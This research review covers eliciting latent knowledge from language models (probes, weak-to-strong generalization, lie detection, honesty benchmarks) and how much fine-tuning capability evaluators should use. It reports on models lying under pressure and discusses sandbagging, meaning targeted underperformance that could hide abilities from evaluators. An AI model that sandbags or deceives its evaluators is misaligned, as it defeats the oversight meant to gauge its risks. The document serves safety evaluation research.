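Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise this loss without tracking the truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. Training may never find that probe, but a probe that tracks the truth can't have a lower loss.

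"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" reports experiments in which unsupervised probes were trained on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes classified the reviews no better than chance, and many detected the random word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, also chosen at random, the probes predicted her opinion.

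In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search matched her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values, so truth and Alice's view were about equally easy to find.

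This looks a lot like the human simulator, although Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe could predict Alice's stated opinion just by checking whether two words in the prompt match. They expect that even better consistency tests could mistake another person's beliefs for the model's knowledge, because those beliefs are consistent too. Representing the beliefs of many different groups would help a model predict internet text.

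A model can represent what people believed in a past era separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for those beliefs was nearly perpendicular to the probe for truth, so a probe could in principle pick out one without the other. But the paper warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

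Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. These included unsupervised methods and ARC's starting point, which is to train on easy questions and hope for honest answers to hard ones. The easy questions were about which of two numbers was larger.

One test used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The character's opinion was presumably the most prominent of these distractions.

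Another test used political statements, and the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct. The answers from every method except one kind of ensemble matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This was true even of the probe trained on easy questions with perfect labels.

The easy questions did help with a problem closer to the SmartVault, where tampering is rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods ranked malicious computer commands below safe ones. They trained the unsupervised methods on sets in which at least 99% of the commands were safe, and none of these methods correctly ranked a random pair of one malicious and one safe command more than 75% of the time. The probe trained on number comparisons was correct 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter version. Combining easy questions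 with unsupervised training solved none of these problems reliably.

### Models trained to err for Bob

A probe can also find the truth when a model's output is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For example, a model checking addition problems with Bob in the prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

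They then trained linear probes on Alice's answers alone. Those labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model will output", which differ only when Bob appears. Most probes on the middle layers generalised to the correct answer. On Bob's questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It still recovered 75% when the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

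Unsupervised probes did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% after training on everyone's questions together. The drop fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding, since Bob's answers gave the probes another consistent pattern to learn.

These results are good evidence that a model can retain the right answer while giving a wrong one, but weaker evidence about the SmartVault. The fine-tuning rewarded each model for giving Alice the truth, which probably kept the truth easy to read from the activations, whereas the SmartVault's predictor gets no training to report hidden tampering.

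### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People who label data for a more capable model will make mistakes, and the model may learn the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by using a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Their measure was

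gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score),

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers nothing.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

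The students learned some of their supervisors' errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point required correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues suspected that this was because the small model's errors were hard to imitate. So they made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt, as an opinion the student could repeat. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence method. The large model's ceiling shows that it could still do the tasks, but training no longer brought out that ability. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to cutting the human simulator's cost to almost nothing.

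Burns and colleagues got a similar result by changing the type of errors in the labels while keeping their number the same. In an experiment with linear probes, students hardly improved on supervisors whose predictions they could reproduce exactly. When the same share of labels was wrong at random, students were much more accurate than their labels. Human errors are not random, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at imitating people, so the researchers' main results may be too optimistic.

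Later papers disagree about how far students can surpass their supervisors. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that a strong model learned to copy a weak model's mistakes, which limited its accuracy. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theory in which weak labels bring out features that the strong model already has, but it assumes that pre-training supplied them. One explanation reviewed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is that training stops before the student has fully absorbed its teacher's errors. If so, a small amount of training can favour truthful answers, and further training can make the student better at imitating its supervisor.

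*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under varied standards of oversight, then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This might elicit more than any real supervisor knows. But the model might instead simulate an unusually well-informed person, which would still fail on tampering that no person could understand.

### Recent attempts to elicit honest answers

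In the clearest recent success, Casademunt and colleagues asked censored Qwen3 models 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. With ten answers to each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts before the honesty fine-tuning and 73% after it.

The emphasis on honesty may not be the main reason the answers became more truthful, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat data and filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information. If so, these methods may do little for a reporter that isn't hiding information but has learned to answer as a person would.

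The answer key also limits the experiment. Its facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and a different model checked them. A reporter that simulated a well-informed foreign journalist would therefore score as well as one that reported Qwen3's own view. Similarly, an informed person could have given Alice's correct answers. These experiments show that cheap elicitation can get past suppression and planted errors, but they can't show what it would produce on a question everyone gets wrong.

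Anthropic researchers got similar results with models that made statements they apparently believed to be false. According to a summary of *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, general honesty fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings. The summary also reports that when the models were asked to classify their own statements, they rated a lie as more likely to be a lie than an honest statement 82% to 88% of the time.

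A model is honest when it states what it believes, whether or not the belief is true, so researchers have to measure honesty separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which was designed to do this, found that most of the leading models it tested scored well on ordinary tests of truthfulness but often lied when pressured to.

It is hard to establish what a model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Such a model may have come to accept the false statement, in which case a lie detector is right not to flag it. They built 13 new models whose written reasoning confirms that they believe the opposite of what they say.

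Even training a detector on genuine lies may not help it catch new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on lies from open-source models. On kinds of lie that were not in the training data, these detectors did barely better than models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors. Tampering that no person can detect would also be missing from any such detector's training data.

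## Fine-tuning budgets in capability evaluations

Before deciding whether to release a model, developers use capability evaluations to try to find out the worst that people could do with it and what it might do by itself. A model that does badly when simply asked for help may do much better with good tools, many attempts and a little further training, so evaluators try to raise its score before recording it.

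METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously, gives several reasons in its guidelines for evaluators to actively try to bring out a model's abilities. If a model's weights are public or stolen, people may fine-tune it to make it more capable. Even if the weights are secure, a popular model has many users trying different prompts and tools, and nobody can predict how well the best of these will work. A developer might also have altered a model so that it fails the tasks in an evaluation but keeps most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide when evaluators try to bring that ability out.

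### Each level of effort is a definition

When evaluators decide how hard to try to elicit a capability, they are choosing a class of procedures and a budget. Suppose a model refuses to discuss breaking into a certain kind of server. A helpful-only version, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing, explains the server's weakness correctly but can't write a working attack until it is fine-tuned on 500 examples. An evaluator who only prompts the released model will report neither the knowledge nor the skill. One who uses the helpful-only version will report the knowledge, and one who fine-tunes it will report both. These evaluators disagree about what the model can latently do only because their budgets differ.

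Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured how much the budget matters. On some tasks, language models do no better than guessing until pre-training has brought their loss below a certain point, and then they start to improve. Snell and colleagues described this as

score = floor + slope × max(E − L, 0),

where L is the model's pre-training loss, which is lower for more capable models, and E is the loss at which the ability first appears. Fine-tuning on the task raised E, so the ability appeared in weaker models, and more examples raised it further. With D examples, the results roughly followed

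E = k × (log D)ᵖ + C,

where k, p and C are constants fitted to each task.

In an invented example, E is 1.8 with prompting, 1.9 after fine-tuning on 300 examples and 2.1 after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model with a loss of 2.0 lacks the ability on the two smaller budgets and has it on the largest. The vagueness problem arises here too, but evaluators can at least calculate how much the verdict depends on the budget.

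Snell and colleagues could sometimes predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation by extrapolating from fine-tuned models back to plain prompting. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model may therefore be seeing an ability that the model lacks but its successor will show when prompted.

### From a best attempt to an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many backdoors (hidden security holes) the model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators choose the measure, build a similar or easier task, elicit the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate to the real measure.

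The best score that evaluators elicit is only a lower bound on the model's capability, since another procedure may do better. Evaluators also need to argue that nobody will do much better, and that argument depends on who they are worried about.

When the concern is human misuse, a red team of testers stands in for the attackers. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result should be at least as good as theirs. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. This argument is fairly convincing as long as nothing changes after the test. When outsiders publish better methods, the terrorists can use them too, so the red team has to repeat its work with those methods. No red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will have access to any model with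 public weights.

A deployed model may also do something dangerous by itself because its real inputs bring out behaviour that the test inputs didn't. If evaluators rely on prompting a helpful-only version, they have to list the ways it might underperform, then argue that helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely.

Each step can fail. The list may be incomplete. Helpful-only training can remove only habits that show up during training. A general aversion to harm probably does show up if some of the training tasks are harmful, but underperformance confined to a few important tasks may not. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were incapable of such targeted sandbagging, but evaluators have to reassess this for each new model.

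Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works if the model underperforms on the training tasks whenever it would underperform on the test tasks, if the training signal penalises underperformance, and if training then removes it.

The requirement that the model also underperform in training is hard to meet when there are few tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set, where training never corrects it. If it underperforms on two, the chance that both are in the test set is still 2 in 9. Evaluators could make the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, but then fine-tuning may teach the skill rather than elicit it. For example, fine-tuning could probably teach even GPT-2, a weak model from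 2019, to misbehave whenever its prompt mentions 2024. Training tasks that are less similar reduce this risk but are more likely to leave underperformance in place.

The training signal can also limit fine-tuning, because people can't demonstrate or reliably grade work that is better than they can recognise. Training on human demonstrations may also make a model do worse by teaching it to work the way people do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, and such training might discourage this.

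Even a good signal may not remove underperformance if evaluators can afford only a handful of demonstrations, or if the model underperforms so rarely that correcting it barely changes the average loss. Redwood Research replies that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, which training should be able to instil with few examples. The results on password-locked models support this, although their developers designed them to underperform. More generally, if a model doesn't cooperate with its evaluators, the elicitation cost they measure can be misleading.

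The argument therefore works better for human misusers, whose skills and money evaluators can at least estimate, than for the model itself.

### Whose budget evaluators use

Evaluators mostly say that they model their effort on likely attackers, but they rarely say how large the resulting budget is.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes its practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The protocol covers attackers with different technical skills, expertise and access to computation. Its techniques include better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It doesn't list fine-tuning, and it gives no figure for how much effort is enough.

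METR wants to measure what a model could do after "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Its guidelines call for at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and pursues goals competently. Evaluators sort the remaining failures by how easy they are to fix. A failure is "spurious" if a bug fix, a better tool or a little training data would remove it and the same fix would work on nearly all other tasks. Refusals are one example, and evaluators may count a run that ends in a refusal as a success. Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure. Evaluators should try to train it away on practice tasks but must leave it uncorrected in the final test.

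This definition depends on how much effort a fix takes, but a failure is spurious only if the fix also generalises. That condition keeps evaluators from patching every task separately and crediting the model with the result. METR describes its advice as informed guesses that it had not tried in a full evaluation. It asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, while accepting that another team might find one within a week by trying 100 strategies.

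The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how leading AI companies calibrate elicitation to what adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and the alternatives to using the model. Some adversaries could remove a model's safeguards, so companies keep low-refusal versions for testing and may fine-tune these further on the ability being evaluated.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full elicitation among the features that companies' safety policies share, but the policies leave many details unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune models on the ability being tested and to match the resources of the relevant attackers. It scores this commitment at 75% and notes that the company could have specified those resources and the amount of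 computation it uses for fine-tuning.

Companies varied in how much they reported about elicitation for actual models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared one model from each of eight developers. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported "custom post-training" of GPT-5, such as helpful-only versions, without saying which tests used it. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. On machine-learning research tasks, it used 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total for each set. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

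The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, that are at least state of the art and that match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. If likely misusers could only type questions into a chat window, matching their capabilities would justify a budget for prompting alone. But the state of the art includes fine-tuning, so the higher standard presumably applies.

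Some evaluators choose that weaker attacker. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, and who can query a commercial service repeatedly but has no laboratory. This attacker can't change the weights, so the definition excludes fine-tuning.

| Evaluator or standard | Budget modelled on | Size of budget | Fine-tuning |
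|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Malicious actors of varying skill and resources | Not stated | Not among the listed techniques |
| METR, 2024 guidelines | Plausible later improvements | Not stated | Yes, at least for basic competence |
| Frontier Model Forum | Realistic adversaries and their alternatives | Not stated | To reduce refusals, sometimes more |
| EU Code, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute | Likely misusers and expected use | Not stated | Listed as an example |
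| *FUSE* | A non-expert who can only send queries | Repeated queries | No |

Evaluators could take dollar amounts from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which groups attackers by what real ones have spent. Its $50,000 to $1 million tier covers buying a cluster of processors to fine-tune an open-weight model, and the September 11 attacks, which cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Large-scale malicious fine-tuning falls in the $1 million to $10 million tier. For a model that cost $100 million to pre-train, that tier is 1% to 10% of the pre-training cost, so Finnveden's 1% would barely cover the cheapest such effort.

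### A third of the training compute

The European Commission also has a compute threshold for when further training makes a new model. Under its guidelines, as summarised in the *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal obligations, if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The obligations cover only the modification. The Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would not meet it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

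The official threshold of one third of the original training compute is far too generous as a boundary between eliciting what a model has and making a different one. For a model trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, someone could fine-tune with almost 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. That is about 33 times the 10²³ operations that the European Commission considers typical for training a whole model with a billion parameters.

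A fine-tuning budget of a third of pre-training is also large enough to teach a model new knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' models, pre-trained on filtered data, caught up on biology after retraining on about 5% as much text as they had seen in pre-training. If that budget counted as elicitation, those models would count as having known biology before the retraining.

The rule also depends on who does the training. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), it applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. Further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. But which company ran the training can't affect whether it taught the model biology. The guidelines also don't say whether small modifications add up, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Ten modifications of 4% each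 would total 40%, which is over the one-third threshold, although each is far below it. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

These features make more sense in a rule for assigning paperwork. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that compute is only an indication of this. Compute can be a poor indication, because fine-tuning can add risk either by improving a model's capabilities or by weakening its safety features, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Removing refusals takes very little compute, so the rule would miss a change that every evaluator who uses a low-refusal model considers important.

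### When taught abilities should count

A definition of latent knowledge should exclude whatever the elicitation taught, but an evaluator worried about misuse should include it, since the danger is the same whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it during elicitation. If a model fails because it doesn't know the date or how its tools work, METR lets evaluators add that information to every prompt and treat the failure as spurious. But if the model lacks a fact that only one task requires, METR counts the failure as real.

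Evaluators estimating what a model might do by itself should usually not count abilities that fine-tuning taught it, since nobody will teach those abilities to the deployed model. Counting them errs on the side of caution because it overestimates the danger, but it can make the estimate useless if fine-tuning would bring almost any model up to the dangerous level.

Even for misuse, evaluators shouldn't count everything that fine-tuning can achieve. Suppose experts write 10,000 detailed examples of a dangerous procedure and a model learns it from them. An attacker who could write those examples would hardly need the model. This is why it matters that the Frontier Model Forum considers an adversary's alternatives, which means comparing what someone can do with and without the model. The information-based definitions make a similar comparison when they subtract the information needed to supply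 the answers directly, but the baselines differ. An attacker's baseline includes textbooks, search engines and other models, so a model can contain a great deal of knowledge about a weapon and add almost nothing to what the attacker could already find.

Counting only the price of computation can also make an attack look easier than it is. In O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtered models, the datasets and tests cost far more than the computation for a fine-tuning run. An attacker without expertise, like the one in *FUSE*, might be able to afford the processors but have no data to train on.

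### Budgets go out of date

The same fine-tuning budget elicits more capability as methods improve. Eli and Joel explain in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* how to express these improvements as a *compute-equivalent gain*, a measure from a 2023 report by Davidson and colleagues. If giving a model a tool improves its score as much as ten times the training compute would, the gain is 10. The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that elicitation techniques give gains of between 5 and 20. A model that seems safely below a dangerous level of capability could therefore cross it without more pre-training.

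A single multiplier hides large differences between tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what post-training can achieve with a given amount of pre-training computation, using scores from about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six tests, it fits an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations of pre-training, the curve is at 83% for following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge) and 54% for the hardest problems in a competition maths test.

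They then checked how quickly the curves went out of date by fitting them to models from one period and counting how many models from the next scored higher. If nothing had changed, 2% would have scored higher. On four of the tests, including MMLU-Pro, the share stayed within two percentage points of that. In maths, however, the curve kept rising.

Models with only pre-training were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it in maths and instruction following. Estimates of what a model knows may therefore stay accurate for longer than estimates of how well it reasons. However, these results don't show how much of the improvement in maths came from elicitation, because post-training can also add new abilities.

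Evaluators could use such curves to check their own work. If they get only 35% on the maths problems from a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations, when others have reached 54% from models pre-trained with the same amount of compute, they have probably missed something. Attackers could still exceed the curve. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise it, and by construction about 2% of models are already above it.

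Elicitation before release may also be getting more thorough. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the amount of unelicited ability has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use so much reinforcement learning. The commenter thinks models may still underperform on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and suggests assuming that better elicitation could raise them to the level they reach on training tasks. Evaluators could use this guess to set a safety margin.

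METR (2024) recommends such a margin to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next evaluation or that outsiders make after stealing the weights. METR's (2025) framework template, based on the EU Code, also includes one. But evaluators can't estimate a margin on a test where the model already scores near the maximum, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of long tasks as nearly saturated.

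The other remedy is to test again. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including after release. If a new test shows that a model on the developer's servers has become dangerous, the developer can restrict access to it. But once the weights are public, people can keep applying better methods to copies the developer no longer controls. The budget for an open-weight model therefore has to allow for methods not yet invented.
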